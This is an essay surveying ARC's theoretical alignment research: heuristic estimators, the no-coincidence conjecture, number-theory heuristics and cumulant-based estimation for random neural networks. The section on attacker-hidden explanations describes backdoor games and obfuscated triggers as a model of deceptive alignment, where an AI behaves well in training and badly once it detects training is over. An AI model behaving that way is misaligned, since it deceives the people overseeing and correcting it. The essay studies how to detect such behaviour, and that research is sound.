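ARC expects the conjecture to be true but probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because one could never rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. Many theoretical computer scientists expect it to be false. If they are right, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) uses a plausible extra assumption to strengthen the conjecture.

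In a comment, Hilton wrote that ARC would also have to abandon the conjecture if property P turned out to be common among random circuits. To discount luck, he explained that ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so if each should happen 1% of the time, about ten will happen by chance and need no explanation.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asked whether random neural networks could replace the circuits. This requires a network's outputs on different inputs to be nearly independent. Using an approximation for wide networks, they showed that the outputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero for a standard Gaussian input.

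The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails the test because its average is about 0.4. If the network's values on two inputs have correlation 0.5 at one layer, the correlation is about 0.61 at the next layer and 0.68 at the one after. Subtracting the average from ReLU makes the same correlation fall to about 0.43 and then 0.36, and it approaches zero as more layers are added.

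Dunbar and Aaronson then stated a version of the conjecture for networks, and said they were agnostic about its truth. In their version, a network has the relevant property if none of the 2ⁿ inputs with entries of +1 and −1 makes all n outputs negative. Each input does so with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of such inputs is about one per network, and if we presume independence, about 37% of networks have none. A verifier can't accept all of those and still reject 99% of networks. Asking about only half of the outputs would repair the statement, because the expected number of such inputs would then be 2^(n/2).

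Another difficulty is that the outputs of random reversible circuits of polynomial size have exponentially small dependence. Dunbar and Aaronson could show only polynomially small dependence for networks of comparable size.

### Explanations that an attacker hides

The no-coincidence conjecture is about whether an explanation exists, but finding one can be much harder, especially if someone has hidden it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a function with outputs 0 and 1. The attacker then receives a random input, called the trigger, and produces a second function that gives a different output on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary random input or the altered function with the trigger,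 and has to work out which.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, functions that output 1 above some cutoff on a line have VC dimension 1, because no cutoff gives 1 at the lower of two points and 0 at the higher. The defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, until it reaches one half. A good defence is to learn from random examples what the function should output on the suspicious input, repeat this many times and take a vote.

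When the defender has only polynomial time, any efficiently learnable class is still defendable, but general circuits are not if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that an obfuscator exists that can rewrite circuits so that nobody can efficiently distinguish two with the same behaviour. The attacker can then take a circuit with random-looking outputs, change one output and obfuscate the result. The explanation still exists, because anyone with the secret key that generated the original outputs could easily find the change.

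The defender can do much better when the function is a decision tree, which checks one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer. A tree with 1,000 endpoints checks 30 or more bits on at most about one random input in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore lie at the end of a long path in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender can run the tree once on the suspicious input and flag it if the path is too long. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses the structure of the tree and needs no other inputs.

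An obvious analogue for logical formulas is to look for a gate that receives an unusual pair of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this method. Like the original function, it outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1, and the two differ only when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1. Yet on random inputs, every gate in the formula receives every possible pair at least one time in eight. A simpler formula with the same behaviour contains a revealing gate, so a defender might succeed by rewriting the formula first. Nobody has turned this idea into a general defence.

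### Random constraint problems and permanents

ARC's recent algorithms apply to cases with no attacker. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers problems of estimating the average of a product of many simple random factors. One example is random #3-SAT, the problem of counting the settings of some true-or-false variables that satisfy a random list of conditions, each of the form "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". A single condition holds for seven settings in eight, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate that 49/64 of settings, or 76.6%, satisfy two conditions.

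Shared variables change this. Suppose the conditions are "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or x₄ or x₅". They can't both fail, because x₁ would have to be both false and true, so 75% of assignments satisfy both. If both conditions contain x₁ without the "not", they fail together more often than independent conditions would, and about 78.1% of assignments satisfy both. With hundreds of conditions, such corrections interact in too many ways to list.

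ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, so the description never becomes too large. The simplification keeps the information most likely to affect the final average, given the kind of random factors still to come. Finding that information is a linear algebra problem. For #3-SAT and the random planes described earlier, the resulting algorithms match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

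Results for permanents are more mixed. For a matrix of random +1s and −1s, the terms in the sum are uncorrelated, so guessing zero beats any feasible amount of sampling. ARC calls this case trivial. When the entries are 0 or 1, the terms share structure, and ARC's method still does worse than sampling.

This doesn't conflict with the hardness results, which concern worst-case inputs, because ARC asks only for a small average error over random instances. The problems come from computer science, but Hilton, Wilson Wu and Winer, who wrote the detailed notes on them, are not known to have trained in that field.

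### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the best-known hardness assumptions in computer science. ETH was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether conditions like those above can all hold at once, needs time exponential in the number n of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. OpenAI had announced another refutation the day before, with a running time of roughly exp(n/√log n), according to Aaronson (2026).

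ARC's results rely on different assumptions:

| Result | Assumption behind it | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can compute total tour weights quickly | P ≠ NP | None |
| Property P has no perfect verifier | NP ≠ coNP | None |
| Property P is an outrageous coincidence | Random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles | None |
| General circuits are not defendable | One-way functions and obfuscators exist | None |
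| ARC's #3-SAT estimates match sampling | No hardness assumption | Exact counting is faster in theory |

Popular AI (2026) noted in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation does not establish that P = NP. Some obfuscation constructions require problems that resist attacks that take longer than polynomial time, but typically only attacks that take time 2^(nᵟ), for some δ that may be well below 1. The new algorithms take much longer than that.

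The refutation comes closest to ARC's work on #3-SAT, since both new algorithms also count solutions. When the required accuracy is so extreme that sampling would need an enormous number of runs, counting exactly now takes less time than sampling. This has no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

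### Where the training falls short

Computer scientists usually begin with a formal problem, and much of ARC's work doesn't have one. Neyman, in *ARC progress update*, calls even the matching sampling principle a "semi-formalization". The 2022 paper asks for an estimator that accepts good arguments and rejects spurious ones, but its authors could not define a spurious argument. A formal statement can also fail to capture the idea behind it. ARC concedes that someone may find a clever sampling method that makes the no-coincidence conjecture trivially true, in which case ARC would want to reword it. A proof of the current version might therefore reveal little about explanations.

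Planning for the worst case can also mislead. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training and badly once it detects that training is over. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuit, although a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense. People who train a network also have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the backdoor game lacks. In these respects the game is too pessimistic about trained networks.

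It is too optimistic in another respect, because the attacker has to plant the backdoor at a random trigger, whereas a deceptive network's bad behaviour need not occur on random inputs. The voting defence may work only because the trigger is random. The defence also relies on learning, and in the scenario that worries ARC, a similar learning process produced the deception.

Computer scientists are best at handling random and adversarial cases, but the weights of a trained network are neither random nor chosen by an adversary. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests a way to connect trained networks to the random case, using advice that describes a more structured probability distribution, chosen so that the trained weights look like a typical draw from it. The estimator would then treat the network as random.

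## What do number theory and other pure mathematics contribute?

The 2022 paper that introduced heuristic estimators opens with a question about prime numbers, but there is no sign that ARC went on to recruit analytic number theorists, who study how primes are distributed among the whole numbers. The one number theorist known to have worked there, Robinson, trained in algebraic number theory. None of ARC's named visitors or collaborators can be identified as an analytic number theorist, though one could be among the many whose fields ARC doesn't mention. Number theory is not among the preferred backgrounds listed for prospective MATS fellows, which are machine learning theory, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science.

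What ARC took from analytic number theory was a way of guessing, and a stock of examples in which the guesses usually work.

### How many twin primes are there?

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Christiano and colleagues presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent. The chance of both is then 1/(ln N)², and the expected number of twin primes up to N is N/(ln N)². This number grows without limit, so if the pairs are also independent of one another, there are infinitely many twin primes with probability 1.

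The rule comes from a 2012 blog post by Tao, who gave it in two versions. In the basic version, one treats events as independent unless there is an obvious reason for them to be strongly correlated. In the advanced version, one first accounts for any obvious cause of correlation, then presumes independence only for what is left.

Twin primes need the advanced version, because x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. They are both odd half the time, rather than a quarter of the time as they would be if they were independent, and this doubles the estimate. Larger primes lower the estimate. For example, 3 can't divide both numbers, so it divides one of them more often than it would divide at least one of two independent numbers.

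| Prime | Chance that it divides neither number | Chance under independence | Correction | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | × 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | × 3/4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | × 15/16 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | × 35/36 | 1.37 |

The remaining primes bring the product down to 1.32, so the estimate rises by about 30%. There are about 809 trillion twin prime pairs below 10¹⁸. The first estimate gives 582 trillion and the corrected one gives 769 trillion. The corrected estimate is still too low because it uses the density of primes near 10¹⁸ for the whole range, although smaller numbers are more often prime. Letting the density vary gives 809 trillion.

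The basic heuristic also gives probability 1 to the false statement that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many x. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance. They expect about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four, which is a little lucky but no reason to suspect a hidden pattern. The second, which the stated probabilities don't cover, is the possibility that somebody will notice a connection that changes the estimate completely.

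A proof has to rule out every such connection, and nobody has done this for twin primes. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million, and within about a year other mathematicians had lowered the figure to 246. In *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026), Stadlmann lowered it to 240 by combining an established theorem about how primes are distributed among remainders with newer results of the same type. Days later Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, announced a bound of 186. Su had started work with an OpenAI model in mid-August and reached 186 before Stadlmann published. *Clusters of primes revisited* (October 2026) lists at least seven papers from that year on gaps between primes.

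Su told Han (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the twin prime conjecture was still far off. Even with a strong unproved conjecture, the method only brings the gap down to 6. It can't go lower because of the parity barrier, which means roughly that such methods can't distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number.

Analytic number theorists spend years learning to prove results of this kind, but deriving the estimate N/(ln N)² and its correction requires only the prime number theorem and some elementary probability. This may be why ARC could use the field's examples without hiring its specialists, although ARC has not said so.

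### Random sets in place of the primes

Even the density of primes near x, 1/ln x, has a heuristic derivation. A number is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and a prime p divides a random number with probability 1/p. Christiano and colleagues treat these events as independent, multiply the factors (1 − 1/p), and solve for a self-consistent density.

The derivation is delicate because its result depends on which primes are included. For numbers near a million, the true density is about 7.2%. Multiplying the factors for all the primes below a million gives only 4.1%, because divisibility by one prime is not independent of divisibility by another. For example, no number below a million has two different prime factors above 1,000. Stopping at 1,000, which is enough to determine whether a number is prime, gives 8.1%. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have trouble choosing between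 these calculations.

In the 1930s the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér suggested replacing the primes with a random set that includes each number x with probability 1/ln x. If a statement is almost certainly true of the random set, one guesses that it is also true of the primes. Up to 10¹², for example, the random set has about 37.6 billion members on average, and its size typically differs from that average by about 190,000. The number of primes is about 38,000 below the average, well within the typical variation.

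The Riemann hypothesis is essentially the claim that the count of primes never strays much further from its expected value than a random count would. It was one of the biggest open problems in mathematics until November 2026, when a proof found with AI confirmed what the random model had suggested. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, from Plus Maths, discusses the proof.

Cramér's random model of the primes predicts too few twin primes because half the members of its random set are even. Number theorists judge informally which questions the model suits and which corrections it needs, and an estimator would need a rule for both. One obvious candidate would allow any conclusion at all, as Christiano and colleagues point out. It lets people prove facts about the primes and then consider only random sets that share those facts.

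The primes have the property "this set is exactly the primes below a million, or it contains no twin pair between 1,000 and a million", because the first half is true of them. A random set is much more likely to satisfy the second half than to match the primes exactly. So almost all random sets with the property lack twin pairs above 1,000, and someone who treats the primes as a typical set with the property would wrongly conclude that they do too. Every fact used in the argument is true. A number theorist would immediately reject the argument as a trick, but it is difficult to say precisely what makes it one.

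### Fourth powers and cubes

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in the 1990s, so researchers can compare heuristic estimates with the proven answer.

For n = 4, suppose b is no larger than a. Then a⁴ + b⁴ lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴. There is one such sum for each b from 1 to a, and the range contains about 0.19a fourth powers among its a⁴ numbers. If the sums and fourth powers are distributed independently, the expected number of matches is about 0.19/a². The range contains no fourth power when a is below 6 and one when a = 6, where the chance of a match is 1/216, or about 0.5%. Combining all values of a gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists.

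Christiano and colleagues then revise this figure four times:

| What they take into account | Effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | One case removed | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by any whole number gives another | × 0.61 | 1.4% |
| The sums and the fourth powers both crowd toward the low end of the range | × 1.18 | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | × 4/3 | 2.2% |

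The first revision needs only arithmetic. The fourth power in the range is 7⁴, and 7⁴ − 6⁴ is 1,105, which falls between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1,296. (The paper mistakenly puts it between 4⁴ and 5⁴, but this doesn't affect the result.) The second revision uses the fact that a solution in which a and b share a factor is a multiple of a smaller solution, so one needs to count only the pairs with no common factor, which are about 61% of all pairs.

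The last revision combines two opposite effects. If 5 divides a, it doesn't divide b, so a⁴ + b⁴ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. For a match, c⁴ must also leave remainder 1, and this makes a match four times as likely as before. If 5 doesn't divide a, the sum usually leaves remainder 2, which no fourth power does, and a match is 4/5 as likely as before. The first case covers a sixth of the relevant pairs and the second covers the rest, so the average is 4/3.

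Other divisors adjust the estimate further in both directions. There is in fact no solution, and none of these arguments brings the estimate close to that answer. Checking cases does bring it close, because large values of a add little to the estimate. After a modest number of checks, the estimated chance that there is no solution for any n above 3 is 99.99%.

For cubes, the same method gives about 0.26/a expected matches for each a. The expected total grows very slowly, from about one solution with numbers up to 100 to two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. Because it grows without limit, the estimated probability that a solution exists is 1. A search up to a million finds none. That would happen about 5% of the time if the estimate were right, so it hints that the estimate is wrong but isn't decisive.

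The fault is in treating different values of a as independent. If a³ + b³ = c³ and a is larger than b, some algebra shows that

[b(a³ + c³)]³ + [c(a³ − b³)]³ = [a(b³ + c³)]³.

A single solution would thus produce an endless series of larger ones. Christiano and colleagues use a longer identity of the same kind, and careful analysis of it gives the stronger result that every large solution comes from a smaller one. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. Mathematicians found this identity centuries before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem in general.

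Such identities exist because the cubic equation describes an elliptic curve, on which known solutions can be combined to make new ones. Algebraic number theorists study this kind of structure, so Robinson's speciality bears more on why these estimates fail than on how they are made. There is no evidence that ARC recruited him for that reason.

For a similar equation, the heuristic estimate was right. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions. The estimate again gives infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and in the smallest solution d is 422,481. Christiano and colleagues regard the cubic equation as an unusual exception. But the crude estimates for the two equations look much the same, and it takes some algebra to find out which to trust.

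### A supply of test cases

To find out how widely such arguments apply, Christiano and colleagues took a random sample from the 105 pages then in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a probabilistic argument they considered convincing for more than 75% of the conjectures. About 30% needed only Cramér's model, and about 6% needed the method used above for Fermat's equation. More than half of the successes must therefore have needed something else, and Christiano and colleagues describe many of these arguments as ad hoc.

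They warned against taking the numbers too seriously. The same people found and judged the arguments, and without a formal definition of a heuristic argument they could not check how often an equally convincing one would support a false conclusion. This is a serious gap because people who already expect a conjecture to be true can adjust an argument until it supports the conjecture. Some problems that were open in 2022 have also since been solved.

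The authors thought an expert in number theory could probably raise the figure above 90%, since most of their failures involved advanced statements that they found hard to assess. This is the clearest place in the paper where a specialist would have helped, but only by adding examples, and the authors already had more than any estimator could handle.

They wanted to use the list as a test. For many of these conjectures, number theorists would be astonished if a new argument changed the estimate much. A good estimator should therefore accept the standard argument for, say, the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, and keep roughly the same estimate even when an opponent adds misleading arguments. Anyone could pass a fixed test by writing the answers into the estimator, so the plan was to keep a large set of examples private. In 2025 ARC turned to matching sampling, which gave it a different test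 that doesn't depend on an expert's sense of what would be surprising. Number theory has mattered less to ARC's daily work since then.

Mathematicians also believe conjectures on grounds that such an estimator would not capture. *Is it plausible* (2023) discusses one of these, reasoning from consequence, in which confidence in a statement grows as people find that it implies true things. Another is checking many special cases. Christiano and colleagues left such evidence aside because they wanted arguments that give a reason for the answer.

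### Training whose theorems go unused

None of the algorithms described so far depends on set theory, Hilton's field, and the theorems of algebraic number theory have just as little to do with random neural networks. Combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, is more relevant because estimating tours or permanents is a combinatorial problem, although no author's biography lists combinatorics as a speciality.

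ARC's researchers have said little publicly about what they gained from their doctoral subjects. The requirements listed on MATS are a strong undergraduate background in mathematics, "mathematical maturity", and the ability to do productive research without a formal problem statement. These are general enough to suit a set theorist as well as a number theorist, and they don't explain how either subject helps.

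In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that when a computation has surprised people, they have in essentially every case eventually understood it well enough for their analysis to agree roughly with experiment. He thinks most working mathematicians and physicists believe some form of this, and he cites the history of mathematics as a reason to be optimistic that neural networks can be explained too. His standard for success is that predictions about a large model match experiment as well as estimates in physics or number theory do.

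The cubes fit this account, since the missing solutions turned out to have a reason. However, mathematicians choose which puzzles to work on and tend to publish the ones they solve. A surprising pattern that nobody could explain might have attracted less attention, so the historical success rate probably overstates how often such patterns can be explained. That rate also concerns patterns people found by hand, while the behaviour of a trained network comes from an automated search through a vast number of possible settings.

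Beyond this, the value of the training can only be inferred from the work. Set theorists prove that certain statements can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms. ARC faces a similar question, because it expects its no-coincidence conjecture to be true but unprovable, and the 2022 paper cites essays by John Conway and Freeman Dyson on statements of that sort. A set theorist would at least be used to asking what could count as evidence when a proof is impossible. This benefit is plausible, but nothing shows that Hilton's background led to any particular result.

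The habit of looking for counterexamples is more visibly useful, because definitions in this field often fail on an object that nobody had in mind, such as the rigged property of the primes or the estimator with the answers written in. Pure mathematicians learn to search for such objects before trusting a definition, and to ask which assumption allowed them. Theoretical computer scientists learn this too, and two of the three people who wrote the 2022 paper are known to have trained in that field, so ARC could have found the skill without hiring any pure mathematicians.

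The effect of mathematical training is harder to judge because of who chooses and completes it. People who finish a doctorate in pure mathematics were usually good at abstract reasoning when they started, and they might have done equally well at ARC after a doctorate in another subject. Robinson's case is better evidence than Hilton's, because Hilton already had experience of AI, while Robinson's biography mentions no AI research before ARC. Robinson co-wrote the paper on random MLPs, so at least one person has moved from a distant branch of pure mathematics to a central result on neural networks.

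## What do probability and statistical physics contribute?

The main ideas behind the algorithm in the 2026 paper on random MLPs come from probability, and physicists had long used many of them to study systems with huge numbers of interacting parts.

The networks in the paper take n numbers as input, where n is the width. Each hidden layer multiplies its n values by an n × n weight matrix and applies an activation function, usually ReLU, to each result. A final matrix then produces n outputs. All the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard way to set up a network before training. The task is to estimate the average of each output when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Wu and colleagues do this without running the network on any input. They start from the known input distribution and approximate how each layer changes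 it.

### Fixed weights and random weights

Physicists distinguish two kinds of average for a system with random but frozen features, such as a metal with scattered impurities. A quenched average keeps the impurities fixed and averages over everything that still varies. An annealed average also averages over the impurities' positions. In a random network, the weights correspond to the impurities. The quenched average is one particular network's output averaged over inputs, while the annealed average is taken over the choice of weights.

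The annealed average can be very different from the average for a particular network. Each final weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so the annealed average of every output is exactly zero. But for a particular wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the average of each output is typically about 0.8 above or below zero. Finding out whether it is above or below requires looking at the weights, and Wu and colleagues set out to solve this problem.

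Most theory of wide random networks instead holds the inputs fixed and averages over weights. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) point out a drawback of this approach in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*. In the limit of infinite width, the theory compares two images only by the sum of the products of their matching pixels. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way doesn't change these sums, so the theory's predictions stay the same even though the shuffling destroys the images' visible structure.

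Wu and colleagues' algorithm estimates the quenched average for one network at a time. They judge it by its squared error, averaged over many networks with random weights, so it may still do badly on a few unusual networks.

### From the input through the weights

The algorithm describes each layer's distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the covariances, including each variable's covariance with itself, which is its variance. For two variables,

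E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + κ(X, Y),

where κ(X, Y) is their covariance. The presumption of independence is therefore the guess that a second-order cumulant is zero. A third-order cumulant is what remains of the average product of three variables once the means and covariances have accounted for their share, and higher orders continue the pattern. Since all cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian, they measure how far a distribution is from being Gaussian.

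The input is easy to describe. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.

The weight matrix is also straightforward, because each new value is a weighted sum of old ones, and the cumulants of a weighted sum follow exactly from the cumulants of its parts. The covariance of two new values is the sum of the old covariances, each multiplied by one weight from each of the two weighted sums. A third-order cumulant takes three weights, and so on. The difficulty is the amount of arithmetic. At width 256 there are 65,536 covariances, about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, though many are duplicates.

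Multiplying by the weights also makes the higher cumulants small. Each new value is the sum of many small contributions, so by the central limit theorem its distribution is close to Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the old values. For different neurons, a covariance is typically of order 1/√n, a third-order cumulant of order 1/n, and a fourth-order cumulant of order 1/n^(3/2). In a wide network, one can therefore ignore cumulants above some low order and still get a good estimate.

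### Through a ReLU

The activation function is harder to handle, because its average output usually differs from its output at the average input. For example, a standard Gaussian has mean 0 and ReLU(0) = 0, but the average of ReLU over a standard Gaussian is about 0.399.

Wu and colleagues deal with this by Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first few of these are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. They suit Gaussian variables because the product of any two different ones averages to zero over a standard Gaussian. The expansion of ReLU begins

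ReLU(z) = c₀ + c₁z + (c₂/2)(z² − 1) + (c₃/6)(z³ − 3z) + …

Each coefficient is the average, over a standard Gaussian, of ReLU times the matching polynomial. This gives c₀ = 0.399, c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = 0.399 and c₃ = 0. Stopping after the c₂ term gives 1.997 at z = 2, where ReLU is 2, and 0.199 at z = 0, where ReLU is 0. The fit is poor near the corner at zero, but this quadratic has the smallest mean squared error of any over a standard Gaussian.

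The coefficients also describe how the average output changes with the mean of the Gaussian input. At a mean of zero, the average output is c₀, its first derivative with respect to the mean is c₁ and its second derivative is c₂. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, stated their version of the next formula in terms of these derivatives.

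Now take two standard Gaussian values with correlation ρ, and apply ReLU to both. The covariance of the outputs is

c₁²ρ + c₂²ρ²/2 + c₃²ρ³/6 + …

Two neurons in the first hidden layer of a network of width 100 typically have a correlation of about 0.1. At that correlation, the first term is 0.025 and the second is 0.0008, and their sum matches the exact answer, 0.0258, to four decimal places.

| Correlation before ReLU | First term | First two terms | Exact covariance after ReLU |
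|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0250 | 0.0258 | 0.0258 |
| 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.1449 | 0.1453 |
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.3296 | 0.3408 |

Hermite coefficients include all the effects of a neuron's mean and variance. For a Gaussian with a different mean or variance, the algorithm computes new coefficients. A Taylor series, which expands a function around a single point, would not work as well. ReLU has a corner at zero, so it has no Taylor series there. Even for a smooth function, infinitely many terms would involve the variance of a single neuron, which does not shrink as the network gets wider, so no cutoff would be safe.

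### When the same neuron appears twice

The last row of the table has a correlation of 1, which is a neuron's correlation with itself. There the two terms give 0.330, about 3% below the exact variance of 0.341. The next layer adds up n of these variances, each multiplied by a squared weight of about 2/n, so the total is about 0.66 instead of 0.68, however wide the network is.

Errors in the covariances between different neurons do less harm because those covariances are small, so their higher powers are tiny. When the algorithm tracks nothing above second order, it uses only the first term for these covariances.

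Wu and colleagues calculate the variance of a single neuron exactly, without the series. They find the average of ReLU², which is 0.5 for a standard Gaussian, and subtract the square of the average of ReLU, which gives 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341. For higher cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, they expand powers of the activation function in the same way.

The algorithms also need a second adjustment when the highest order they track is odd, because repeated neurons make some cumulants of the next order large enough that their total can't be ignored. The simplest case is an algorithm that tracks only means. In the first hidden layer, each value before ReLU has a variance of about 2, so its average after ReLU is 0.564. An algorithm that assumed a variance of 1 would get 0.399. To correct this, the algorithm tracks one extra number, the total variance of the layer. At higher odd orders,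 the extra number is a similar total.

Wu and colleagues tested a version without either adjustment. Its error no longer fell as the networks got wider, and it was not competitive with sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the paper, says that cumulant propagation dates from 2022 but that the adjustments are new and essential. It adds that ARC found them only because its goal was to beat random sampling.

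### Counting connected diagrams

ReLU creates higher-order cumulants even when its inputs have none. Suppose three standard Gaussian values each have correlation 0.1 with the other two. Their third-order cumulant is zero, but after ReLU it is about 0.003.

One can find this number by drawing diagrams. Draw a dot for each output and join the dots with lines, where each line stands for a correlation and contributes a factor of 0.1. A dot with one line contributes c₁, or 0.5, and a dot with two lines contributes c₂, or 0.399. Joining the three dots in a chain gives 0.5 × 0.399 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.001. There are three possible chains, because any of the dots can be in the middle, so together they give 0.003. A triangle gives only 0.00006. The terms in the covariance formula follow the same rule, with one line between two dots for the first term and two lines for the second. (The second term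 needs a factor of one half because swapping the two lines changes nothing.)

Only connected diagrams count. If a line joins two of the dots and leaves the third unconnected, the diagram describes a connection between two outputs, which their covariance already includes. Physicists call this rule the linked cluster theorem, and use similar diagrams to calculate the behaviour of large systems of particles. Wu and colleagues describe their diagrams as essentially the cluster-expansion diagrams of statistical physics. The main difference is that a single link can join three or more points. They need such links once the values entering an activation function have higher-order cumulants.

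The algorithm then repeats the two steps, multiplying by the weights and applying the activation function, until it reaches the output. The final first-order cumulants are its estimates.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove that when the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K and the number of layers is fixed, its mean squared error is at most of order 1/nᴷ. Sampling needs about nᴷ random inputs to reach that accuracy, and each takes about n² steps, so sampling takes time of order nᴷ⁺², compared with nᴷ⁺¹ for the basic algorithm.

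This can gain a factor of n, but K has to be a whole number, and in the worst case rounding it up cancels the whole gain. For example, an error slightly below 1/n² requires K = 3, which is much more accurate and much slower than necessary. The first theorem therefore guarantees only the same performance as sampling, a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε².

The second theorem reduces the time to order n/ε², provided ε² is at most of order 1/n², by storing the highest cumulants more compactly. When K = 3, the algorithm replaces a table of n³ numbers with three matrices, each with n rows, and multiplies each matrix by the weights. This takes time of order n³ instead of n⁴. However, every layer adds columns to the three matrices, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

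Neither theorem gives a guarantee for any particular width, and the target error can shrink like any fixed power of 1/n, but no faster.

The proofs also require polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The sum over diagrams is finite for polynomials but infinite for other functions. Wu and colleagues expect the infinite sum to be an asymptotic series that does not converge at a fixed width. In such a series, a fixed number of terms becomes more accurate as the network gets wider, but adding more terms at one width may eventually make the estimate worse. Probabilists have studied series of this type, called Edgeworth expansions, as corrections to the central limit theorem. Wu and colleagues think this theory would extend their proof, but they have not done the analysis.

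The main step in the proof bounds the size of the true cumulants. Finding their typical size requires averaging products of many random weights. The average of a product of Gaussian variables is a sum over all the ways of dividing them into pairs, a rule that physicists call Wick's theorem and probabilists call Isserlis's theorem. Each pairing gives a new diagram, and each connected piece of the diagram contributes a factor of at most order n, so counting the pieces bounds the size of the cumulant. The authors say that discovering this bound was pivotal to their understanding of the algorithms.

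### Where the algorithm wins and loses

Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on ReLU networks, which the theorems do not cover. They used widths from 4 to 256 and depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, and took the average of about 17 billion sampled runs as the true answer. With a single hidden layer the algorithm is exact, because the values entering the only ReLU layer are exactly Gaussian.

The gains of around 1,000 times with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times with four were for width 256. The losses with eight layers appeared only once the algorithm included fourth-order cumulants. Replacing random inputs with carefully spread-out ones, a common way to improve on sampling, gained only a factor of 1 to 10.

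The losses at eight layers fit the authors' conjecture that the error is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, going from two layers to eight multiplies the error by 4 when K = 1 but by 256 when K = 4, while sampling does not get less accurate with depth. A wider network would restore the advantage over sampling. The measured errors fell with width roughly as predicted, but in narrow networks tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse. The authors believe that an algorithm whose error does not grow with depth is possible, and ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on their algorithm.

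The comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the algorithm often does worse than sampling, because its code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it performs inefficiently. The authors expect better code to fix this.

They got similar results with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh. They computed each function's Hermite coefficients by evaluating it at 100 well-chosen points and taking a weighted average. They concede that this is arguably sampling and therefore not mechanistic, although it involves only a one-dimensional function and never the whole network.

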